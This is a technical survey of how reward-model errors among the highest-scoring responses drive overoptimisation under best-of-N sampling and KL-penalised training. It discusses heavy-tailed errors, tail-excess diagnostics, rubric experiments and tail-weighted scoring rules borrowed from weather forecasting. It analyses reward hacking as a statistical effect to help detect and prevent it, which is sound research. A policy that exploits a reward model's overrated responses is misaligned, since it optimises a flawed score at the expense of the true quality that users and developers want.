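Best-of-N sampling with a large $N$ and strong optimisation under a KL penalty both depend mainly on the highest-scoring responses. The harm from an error therefore depends on where the error lies in the score distribution, and for best-of-N an exact formula describes this dependence.

### The weight on each score quantile

For a given prompt, let $u$ be a response's score quantile, the share of the base policy's responses that score lower. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of the responses at that quantile. $Q$ rises all the way to $u=1$ if the reward model is exact, but may level off or fall if it is imperfect.

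If no two responses tie, the quantiles of $N$ random draws are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A draw at quantile $u$ wins if the other $N-1$ draws are all lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ draws can win, so the winner's quantile has density $N u^{N-1}$, and the expected true reward of best-of-N is

$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) bases its analysis of best-of-N on this representation. The selected response is in the top 1% by score with probability $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 4% at $N=4$, 47% at $N=64$ and 92% at $N=256$.

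Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the same representation to calculate the value of one more draw:

$$V_{N+1} - V_N = \int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

A new draw matters only if it beats the current best. It moves the winner past quantile $u$ if the first $N$ draws are below $u$ and the new one is above, which has probability $u^N(1-u)$. This probability peaks at $u = N/(N+1)$, so the 65th draw helps mainly if $Q$ is still rising near the 98.5th percentile. More draws can make best-of-N worse only if $Q$ falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues also prove that $V_N$ cannot have more peaks and troughs than $Q$.

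Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that $V_N$ has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward. The theorem needs the extra condition that $Q$ switches between rising and falling at most once. For example, suppose that $Q$ is 0 for the lowest-scoring 10% of responses, 0.5 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.1 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 for the top 0.1%. Then $V_N$ has both a peak and a trough, because it rises from 0.41 at $N=1$ to 0.42 at $N=2$, falls to 0.14 near $N=37$, and then climbs towards 1.

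When $V_N$ has a single peak, a developer can find it by setting the derivative to zero. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of responses with both scores and true rewards. In one test, they generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and built a score that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower true rewards. Even when only the top 5% of responses were misscored, the errors hurt best-of-N from about 50 draws onwards. A softer rule, which picks at random but favours high scores, gave about 10% more true reward once they had tuned its temperature.

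### High scores under a KL penalty

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive a similar formula for the KL-penalised policy. They assume that the reward model's score is a function of the true reward, $\hat r = f(r^*)$, and that both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over the base policy's responses. The expected true reward of the optimal policy for $\hat r$ is then

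$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}.$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of a response with score $u$, so it takes the place of $Q(u)$. The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially in $u$ instead of as a power of $u$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response at the top gets 148 times the weight of a median one. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, not on the errors in $f$. With scores on this scale, a temperature of $\beta$ gives nearly the same weights as best-of-N with $N = 1/\beta$.

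The true reward is uniform, so it also equals the win rate against the base policy. Zhang and colleagues plot win rates for reward models that reverse the order of either the best or the worst responses. Errors among the best responses do little harm at first, but as the KL divergence grows, they make the win rate collapse. A model that orders only the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the optimum. The table gives values for two such models, calculated from their formula.

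| Measure | Exact reward | Top 10% in reverse order | Bottom 90% in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 99% | 19% |
| Win rate, $\beta = 0.5$ | 66% | 66% | 45% |
| Win rate, $\beta = 0.1$ | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| Win rate, $\beta = 0.02$ | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Win rate, $\beta = 0.01$ | 99% | 91% | 99% |

The model with 19% accuracy overtakes the one with 99% accuracy at about $\beta = 0.033$, where the KL divergence is 2.4 nats. The four-response example showed the same reversal on a smaller scale.

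Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from failing to tell excellent responses from great ones. Their formula supports a slightly different conclusion, because it gives the most weight to responses with a high predicted reward, which may actually be terrible. Suppose a reward model orders the best 99% of responses perfectly but ranks the worst 1% above them. This model satisfies the theorem's assumptions and has a ranking accuracy of 98%. Its win rate is 60% at $\beta = 0.02$ and 37% at $\beta = 0.01$, far below that of the model that reverses the top 10%. Learning to tell excellent responses from great ones would not correct this error.

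If the score is a function of the true reward, two equally good responses always get the same score, so the assumptions also exclude noise and biases such as favouring longer answers. The uniform distribution matters too, because the KL-penalised policy weights responses by their scores, not their quantiles. A response that scores far above all the others gets much more weight than the formula implies.

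### Experiments with rubrics

Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy among the highest-scoring responses. The base policy rarely produces very good responses, so they took examples from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then revised it to distinguish between two responses. In a longer version, they repeated this revision several times, each time using the two responses from a pool that scored highest under the current rubric. During training, GPT-4.1-mini checked whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

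They used these rewards to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with those from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from a set of 16 leading models. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from the stronger and the weaker Qwen model, counting ties as errors.

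| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
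| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair fits the theorem best. The great pair gave higher accuracy on the stronger responses and lower accuracy on the weaker ones, and the win rate rose in all three domains. In longer training runs, policies trained on the early rubrics peaked and then quickly got worse, while those trained on the refined rubrics declined later.

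Other results fit less well. Adding diversity raised every win rate but lowered accuracy on the stronger responses, so accuracy there cannot explain the whole improvement. The "stronger" responses also came from a different model and were not the highest-scoring outputs of the policy being trained. Unlike the theorem, no experiment changed the errors at the top while holding the other errors fixed.

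GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could inflate the win rates. The score on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria from experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 between the first rubric and the last, so the health results do not depend only on this judge. The experiments are good evidence that comparing strong responses produces better rubrics, but weaker evidence about the mechanism.

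Training an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on strong responses did not have the same benefit. In the health domain, the win rate was 26.8% with a reward model trained on pairs from the base policy and 22.4% with one trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on both kinds of pair raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger model's style.

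### When a very high score stops being good news

Whether $Q$ falls at the top depends on the kind of error. Gui and colleagues analyse scores of the form $\hat r = r^* + \varepsilon$, where the true reward is bounded and the error $\varepsilon$ is independent of it. Their argument is easiest to follow when a response is either correct ($r^*=1$) or wrong ($r^*=0$). A score of $s$ then requires an error of $s-1$ if the response is correct and $s$ if it is wrong. With $p$ for the density of the error and $\mu$ for the share of correct responses, Bayes' rule gives

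$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}.$$

For normally distributed errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the last ratio is $\exp\big((2s-1)/2\sigma^2\big)$, which grows without limit as the score $s$ rises, so a high enough score is almost proof of a correct response. For Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially with scale $b$, the ratio is $e^{1/b}$ at every score above 1, so higher scores add no information. For heavy-tailed errors, such as those with a Student's t distribution, the ratio eventually falls back toward 1 as the score rises, because a huge error is about as likely as a slightly smaller one. An extreme score is therefore almost no evidence that the response is correct.

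| Error | True reward at the top of the scores | Effect of increasing $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | Approaches the best possible | Never harmful |
| Laplace, independent | Settles between the average and the best | Gains level off |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Returns to the base policy's average | Any gain eventually disappears |
| Normal, with the largest variance at low true reward | Approaches the true reward where the variance is largest | Can end below random selection |

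When the errors have heavy tails, the decline can begin at a small $N$. If half the responses are correct and the errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the best $N$ is 11. In simulations, Gui and colleagues found that a higher overall correlation between score and true reward delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For one heavy-tailed error distribution, increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best $N$ from 12 to 32.

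Even normally distributed errors can do harm if their variance depends on the true reward. If scores vary more among bad responses than among good ones, bad responses eventually get nearly all the extreme scores. Gui and colleagues simulated this with true rewards between −1.73 and 1.73 and an average of 0. In the worst case, the true reward fell by 1.94 from its peak, which put best-of-N well below random selection. In another case, it fell even though ranking accuracy was 83%.

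*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the decline sets in. Suppose that correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$N = e^{z^2/2}, \qquad z = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

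If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this is about 7 responses. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000, so a test with a few dozen responses per prompt would catch the first problem but miss the second.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Heavy-tailed errors are even more dangerous under a KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. This policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time and very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score.

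For example, suppose that the base policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1% of its responses raises the average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that exceeds a million in one response out of 100,000 achieves the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, exceeding 1,000 in 1% of responses would raise the average score by about 10 and require a divergence of about 10 nats. When the divergence is close to zero and the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward is almost the same as the base policy's, so a large gain in the average score comes almost entirely from the reward model's errors.

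Best-of-N can select such rare responses only if it first draws them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the score of the selected response grows only as a power of $\log N$. This rules out the most extreme form of the problem, but best-of-N can still lose all its gains in true reward.

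Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a small enough $\beta$ can raise an unbounded true reward as far as one likes. They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model looked roughly normal. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

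If errors are usually light-tailed, heavy tails cannot explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that errors depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, the reward model is exact except on mediocre responses, where it adds normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the true reward back to the average. The same mechanism appears in Gui and colleagues' simulations with unequal variances.

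### Measuring errors at the top

To detect such failures, Gui and colleagues propose a statistic called the tail excess,

$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(Q(u) - \mathbb{E}[r^*]\big)\,du,$$

which is the average true reward of the responses above score quantile $\tau$ minus the average over all responses. A negative value means that the highest-scoring responses are worse than random ones. The statistic depends only on the order of the scores, but it needs the true reward of every response in the test.

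Gui and colleagues tested it on public data with 32 responses per prompt, drawn from four language models on five tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. The tail excess of the top four responses was negative in six of the 65 combinations of thirteen reward models and five tasks, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. The wrong programs with high scores were slightly longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse without errors. The failures also depended on the base policy. For the reward model Eurus-7B, the tail excess was 0.130 on programs from a Llama model and −0.127 on programs from Claude 3 Haiku.

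They then checked whether the statistic could identify where a lower $N$ would help. For each combination, they split the prompts in half, chose the best $N$ on one half and compared it with $N=32$ on the other. They repeated this with the halves swapped, making 130 tests in total. The lower $N$ gave a reliable improvement in nine. The table shows how well three measures predicted these nine cases. The AUC is the probability that a measure gives a higher risk to a case where the lower $N$ helped than to one where it did not, so 0.5 is chance.

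| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 |
| Low ranking accuracy | 0.972 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 |

The difference between tail excess and ranking accuracy is well within the statistical uncertainty. Limiting $N$ wherever the tail excess was negative raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points on the six failing combinations and by 0.9 points across all 65. A softer selection rule did about as well.

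The poor result for the spread of scores matters for methods that work without true rewards. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the shape of the top of the score distribution for each prompt and adjust the selection rule to match. The rule ranges from the exponential weights of the KL penalty to the more cautious linear weights of the chi-squared penalty. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if many responses score close to the maximum of 1, which is not the usual meaning. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 draws, ordinary best-of-N often got worse, and the chi-squared rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule avoided the decline and reached a higher true reward than the chi-squared rule.

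The shape of the score distribution cannot be used to determine whether the highest-scoring responses are correct, and rescaling the scores can change that shape without changing which responses are selected. Gui and colleagues could not test Best-of-Tails because their data lacked scores on a fixed scale, so the AUC of 0.355 is evidence against using score shape alone, not against the whole method.

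### Why ranking accuracy found the same failures

Ranking accuracy can in theory miss a disastrous error among the highest-scoring responses, as it does for the model that overrates the worst 1% of responses. It missed very little in the data of Gui and colleagues, where reward models that ranked the top responses badly also ranked the others badly. The six failing reward models had ranking accuracies between 39% and 54% on the programming task, which is close to guessing or worse.

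The choice of statistic contributed to this agreement. A negative tail excess means the top responses are worse than average, which is a far more serious failure than overoptimisation. The model that reverses only the top 10% has a tail excess of 0.45 over those responses, even though its true reward declines under strong optimisation. Of the six failing reward models, five were never useful enough to have a clear peak followed by a decline. Only Eurus-7B met the study's strict definition of that pattern, peaking at $N=2$ and losing 5.9 percentage points by $N=32$.

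The pool of 32 responses also limited what either measure could detect. Gui and colleagues prove that changing $Q$ only for the top share $\delta$ of responses changes $V_N$ by at most $N\delta$ times the range of the true reward. Even a complete failure in the top 0.1% would lower the share of correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points with $N=32$, but could lower it by 63 points with $N=1{,}000$.

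A second experiment examined higher-scoring answers by sampling 256 per mathematics problem and scoring them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically clear decline. One did when Gui and colleagues gave it only the answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its best $N$ fell from 64 to 4, the tail excess of its top 1% fell from 0.054 to −0.031, and its ranking accuracy fell from 74% to 58%, so both measures again served as warnings. Yet the same reward model was only 57% accurate on answers to the easier GSM8K problems, where larger samples caused no clear decline.

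Ranking accuracy is a reasonable first check for small $N$, because it identifies reward models that are inaccurate across the whole range of responses. It is much less reliable when $N$ is in the thousands or $\beta$ is very small, since a few overrated responses can then decide the result. No experiment here compared the two measures under such strong optimisation.

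## Weighted scoring rules for the tail

If a few overrated responses can decide the result of strong optimisation, an obvious remedy is a loss that gives more weight to the high-reward tail. Forecasters of storms and financial crises have long wanted a similar score for rare events, but the simplest way to build one gives better scores to forecasters who exaggerate the probability of those events.

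### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. Each outcome is a normal draw with variance 2/3 around a mean that varies from case to case. The perfect forecaster knows the mean and reports the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution of outcomes. The extremist knows the mean but always adds 2.5 to it. The table gives average losses for all three. "Top 5%" means the average includes only outcomes above 1.64, and the last column uses a repaired score, the censored likelihood.

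| Forecaster | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, top 5% of outcomes | Censored likelihood, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.16 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.20 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.21 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases, because a test that includes only extreme outcomes never penalises a false alarm. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. It arises when outcomes are hard to predict; if the mean determines the outcome almost exactly, the perfect forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases.

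Weighting a training loss by the outcome has the same effect. In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, using a loss that counted high observed speeds more heavily. On the windiest cases, it scored 26% better than a model trained on the unweighted loss. But it predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether they would occur was 18% worse.

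The dilemma still affects published comparisons. One recent study tested weather models only on record-breaking cases and found that a physics-based model beat the AI models. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) scored all cases with a tail-weighted rule and found that the AI models mostly did better. Their method also corrects each model's systematic errors before scoring it, so the choice of cases may not fully explain the reversal.

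With preference labels, the distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose that annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability 0.8, and that a developer triples the loss whenever $y_1$ wins. Under any strictly proper loss, the best report is then

$$\frac{3 \times 0.8}{3 \times 0.8 + 0.2} = 0.923.$$

In general, weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two outcomes multiply the odds by $w_1/w_2$, which adds $\log(w_1/w_2)$ to the reward gap. In this example, the gap grows by 1.10.

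A developer might well weight each comparison by the quality of the chosen response. Let $w(y)$ be the weight of a comparison that $y$ wins. By the same calculation, a flexible Bradley-Terry model trained on these data learns

$$\hat r(y) = r^*(y) + \log w(y)$$

instead of the true reward $r^*$, up to a constant for each prompt. The KL-penalised policy then multiplies the probability of each response by an extra factor of $w(y)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 3 becomes a factor of about 59,000. Best-of-N is unaffected if $w$ rises with the true reward, because the order of the responses stays the same. If $w$ comes from a flawed measure of quality, such as length, the flaw becomes part of the reward.

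Filtering a benchmark gives the removed pairs a weight of zero. If a benchmark pairs responses from a strong and a weak language model and keeps only the pairs that the strong model won, a reward model that always favours the strong model's style would get a perfect score.

### Repairs from forecasting

Proper alternatives put the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes. The most common one builds on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates a forecast of a number. If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome, then

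$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbf 1\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

At each threshold $z$, the integrand is the Brier score for predicting whether the outcome will exceed $z$. In 2011, Gneiting and Ranjan proposed the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds a weight inside the integral:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf 1\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

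The Brier score is proper at every threshold, and $w(z)$ doesn't depend on the outcome, so the weighted total is proper too. A common choice is $w(z)=1$ above some threshold $t$ and 0 below it. The score is then unaffected by how the forecast distributes probability below $t$, but when the outcome is below $t$, it still penalises any probability the forecast gave to values above $t$.

Wessel and colleagues prove that this version equals the ordinary CRPS on censored data. Censoring replaces every outcome below $t$ with $t$ and moves all forecast probability below $t$ to $t$. If $t$ is 15 metres per second, wind speeds of 3 and 12 both count as 15. A forecaster does not improve their score by telling them apart, but a false alarm still worsens it in either case.

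Diks and colleagues, also in 2011, made similar changes to the log loss. With $f$ for the predicted density, their censored likelihood for outcomes above $t$ is

$$\mathrm{CSL}(F,y) = \begin{cases} -\log f(y) & \text{if } y \ge t,\\ -\log F(t) & \text{if } y < t.\end{cases}$$

They also proposed a conditional likelihood, which is $-\log\big[f(y)/(1-F(t))\big]$ above the threshold and zero below it. Allen (2023) points out in *Weighted scoringRules* that this score does not depend on the predicted probability of crossing the threshold. A forecaster who makes every storm ten times too likely is not penalized if the relative probabilities of different storms are right. The censored likelihood does penalize this error, because it equals the conditional likelihood plus the cross-entropy for whether the outcome crosses $t$. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, both the censored likelihood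 and the threshold-weighted CRPS restored the correct ranking of the three forecasters.

A proper tail-weighted score can also reveal differences that an average hides. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes a comparison of temperature forecasts by meteorologists and an automated system. Ordinary squared error showed no significant difference, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at predicting extremes.

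### What a reward model would have to predict

All these scores require a predicted distribution for a numerical outcome. The likelihood scores require its density, while random draws are enough to estimate the threshold-weighted CRPS. A Bradley-Terry model provides neither a density nor draws, because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, the absolute value of its reward has no probabilistic meaning. For an outcome with only two possible values, such as a comparison, the CRPS reduces to the Brier score, and a threshold weight only multiplies it by a constant.

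To use these scores, a reward model would have to predict a distribution for something the data record, such as the 1-to-10 ratings annotators would give a response. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) develops a reward model with the right form of output, a distribution of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) uses the ordinary CRPS to train language models that predict numbers. It treats several sampled answers as one forecast and rewards each answer by how much it improves the forecast's score. No published work appears to have applied a threshold-weighted CRPS or a censored likelihood to a reward model. The evidence on how these scores behave comes from weather and economic forecasting.

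Prompts differ in how widely their responses vary in quality, which would create a further problem for a distributional reward model. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, explain that the CRPS gives more weight to cases with more uncertain outcomes. Prompts with widely spread ratings could therefore dominate the average score. The paper's scaled version divides the score by its expected value under the forecast, then adds the logarithm of that expected value. The scaled score is still proper, and it counts errors in the tail equally whatever the spread.

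Ordinary comparisons can approximate a threshold-weighted CRPS if one response in each pair serves as a fixed reference. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to assuming that an annotator's impression of a response is its reward plus logistic noise, and that the response wins if this impression exceeds the reference's reward $z$. The Brier score on the comparison is then the integrand of the CRPS at threshold $z$. Comparing every response with a few fixed references, most of them strong, therefore puts extra weight on high thresholds without a new kind of label.

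These comparisons should still pair some excellent responses with ordinary and bad ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 responses are excellent, and that a reward model gives its top score to those 10 and to 40 bad ones. The model looks perfect if we check only the excellent responses. But best-of-N with a large $N$ would choose among the 50 top-scoring responses and pick a bad one 80% of the time.

### When a weighted comparison stays proper

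Developers can also keep ordinary comparisons and give each pair a weight $v$. The expected loss on the pair becomes $v\,S(p,q)$, which is still lowest at $p=q$ as long as $v$ does not depend on the label. The weight may depend on the prompt, both responses and anything else the developer knows before the annotator answers. A flexible model learns the same probabilities with or without the weights, but a limited model makes different errors.

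One such weight is $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the higher of the two responses' quantiles under a frozen reference score, for example from an older reward model. This weight imitates the emphasis of best-of-N on high-scoring responses. The reference model must not have trained on the same labels, because if it has memorised them, its scores and the weight depend on which response won.

Weighting graded labels by strength needs similar care because it changes the best report. Suppose that 80% of annotators slightly prefer $y_1$ and 20% strongly prefer $y_2$. If strong preferences have three times the weight of slight ones, the best report falls from 0.8 to 0.57. With five times the weight, it falls to 0.44, and the model favours $y_2$. A developer may want strong preferences to count for more, but the best report is then no longer the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$.

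Weights based on the evaluated model's own scores create a different problem, because the model can lower its loss by changing the weights. Suppose each pair's weight is the exponential of its average score. Subtracting 10 from every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged but divides the loss by about 22,000.

Using the model's own quantiles prevents this trick, but the model can still lower its loss by giving low scores to responses that annotators disagree about, however good those responses are. Suppose annotators split evenly on one pair and 90% prefer the same response in another. Even with perfect predictions, the expected cross-entropies are 0.69 and 0.33. If the pair with the higher average score has three times the weight, the total loss is 2.40 when the disputed pair scores higher and 1.67 when it scores lower. Comparisons between responses from different pairs would limit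 this effect, if the data contain enough of them. During training, a developer can remove the incentive by treating the weights as constants when computing the gradient.

A model's own scores are still useful for checking its calibration. Lerch and colleagues explain that it is legitimate to group cases by the forecast but not by the outcome. A developer can therefore check whether a reward model's predictions are right for the responses it scores highest. Comparing two models' losses, each on its own top responses, is less informative because the models are then tested on different responses.

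### Near-certain comparisons and excellent responses

Weighting extreme preference probabilities emphasizes pairs with a large reward gap, whether or not the responses are good. If two terrible responses have true rewards of −6 and −1, the better one is preferred with probability 0.993, compared with 0.62 for two excellent responses with rewards of 5 and 5.5. Exponential loss puts more of its threshold weight near 0 and 1 than cross-entropy does, so switching to it increases the relative weight of the terrible pair. Weighting pairs by response quality gives more weight to the excellent pair instead.

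Cross-entropy is nearly flat for large gaps, so a small error in the reward gap already adds about 35 times as much loss on the excellent pair as on the terrible one. Excellent pairs have little influence on the average only because the base policy rarely produces them. Weighting the pairs or collecting more of them can correct this, but changing the loss function can't.

A comparison between an excellent response and a terrible one has a near-certain outcome and is relevant to the high-reward tail. It can expose the most harmful kind of error, a terrible response with a top score. Weighting pairs by the higher of their two reference quantiles includes these comparisons, while using the lower quantile or the average would give them less weight.

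### Costs in the bulk of the distribution

If a model cannot fit the whole distribution, training it on a tail-weighted score can worsen its overall forecast, even when the weighted score is proper. Wessel and colleagues trained wind-speed models on the threshold-weighted CRPS and compared them with models trained on the ordinary CRPS. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, the weighted score on new data improved by 1.3% on average, and by up to 2.5% in some groups of stations. The ordinary CRPS got worse by 3.6% for one family of distributions and 2.9% for another. With a threshold at the 80th percentile, both the gain and the loss were smaller.

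Wessel and colleagues reduced this trade-off by adding 20 times the threshold-weighted score to the ordinary CRPS. For the first family, training on this sum nearly matched purely weighted training in the tail and made the ordinary CRPS only 1.6% worse. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained models also worked well. A similar compromise for reward models would be to give every comparison some weight, and more to those involving top responses.

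The trade-off is more severe for some models than for others. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, trained linear models and neural networks on Dutch wind speeds. Compared with training on the ordinary CRPS, training a linear model with a score that counted only thresholds above 12 metres per second improved its forecasts above 15, but made its Brier score about 50% worse at some lower speeds. The best neural networks improved at high speeds with no noticeable loss elsewhere.

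The neural networks worked best with a weight function that rose much less steeply with wind speed. It gave a wind of 20 metres per second about 1.6 times the weight of still air, while one that suited the linear models gave it about 50 times the weight. When Hakvoort and colleagues trained a neural network with the steeper function, it did worse at nearly all wind speeds. The gentler function hardly changed the linear model. Replacing the linear model with a neural network improved the forecasts more than tuning the weight did.

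A reward model built from a large language model is closer to the neural networks, so a mild weight may be the safer starting point. The comparison is loose, though, because wind stations record the actual speed every time, whereas a reward model has only noisy labels and very few of them near the top.

### Sampling error

Heavy weights make an average depend on fewer observations. Suppose that a developer draws pairs at random from the base policy and gives each the weight $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the higher reference quantile. If losses vary about equally across pairs, the weighted average over 100,000 comparisons is only as precise as an unweighted average over about

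$$100{,}000 \times \frac{4N}{(N+1)^2},$$

which is 6,100 comparisons for $N=64$ and 400 for $N=1{,}000$. The developer can avoid much of this loss by choosing pairs for labelling with probability proportional to their weight. The expected loss stays the same up to a constant factor, and the selection is legitimate because it happens before anyone sees a label.

Wessel and colleagues found that weighted training needed a lot of data. With 21 months of observations from a single station, it helped little, and higher thresholds required more stations. Small samples are also a problem for evaluation. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the ordinary log loss was often better than the weighted scores at detecting which of two forecasts was correct. The theoretical reason is that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods on all the data, and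 censoring discards some of that information.

When the threshold is very high, weighted scores can favour the wrong forecast. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared two imperfect forecasts, one of which had tails that were much too light. As the threshold rose, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood increasingly favoured the light-tailed forecast. If no outcome in the sample crosses the threshold, these scores favour whichever forecast gives the lowest probability of crossing it.

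The choice of threshold can also determine which imperfect forecast scores better. In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) simulated two flawed forecasters whose ranking reversed at about the 96th percentile. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can therefore choose which forecaster ranks first. Both this paper and the one by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues discuss letting forecast users choose the weight. For a reward model, the planned $N$ or $\beta$, which the developer usually knows in advance, is a good guide to the weight.

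### What expected scores cannot identify

No choice of weight can capture certain properties of the tail. Taillardat and colleagues call two distributions tail equivalent if the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding a value approaches a positive constant as that value grows. They prove that, for any fixed weight function, a forecast that is not tail equivalent to the true distribution can have an expected weighted CRPS arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb extended the result to all proper scoring rules in 2019.

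The idea behind these proofs is simple. Take the true distribution $F_1$ and mix in a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of a distribution $F_2$ with a heavier tail:

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,F_1 + \varepsilon\,F_2.$$

Far enough into the tail, $F_2$ determines how quickly the probabilities of extreme values fall, however small $\varepsilon$ is. But the expected score hardly changes, because nearly all outcomes come from the correct part.

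Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to ordinary statistics. Mixing a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of a suitable $F_2$ into $F$ can also raise the variance to any larger value, yet nobody concludes that scoring rules are useless for ordinary forecasts. With $n$ observations and a very small $n\varepsilon$, no method could tell the two distributions apart. Wessel and colleagues add that the two tails may differ only beyond any value anyone will observe. In their simulation, 1,000 observations were enough to estimate the heaviness of a tail quite precisely with the threshold-weighted CRPS, but not with the ordinary CRPS when the centre of the distribution also had to be estimated.

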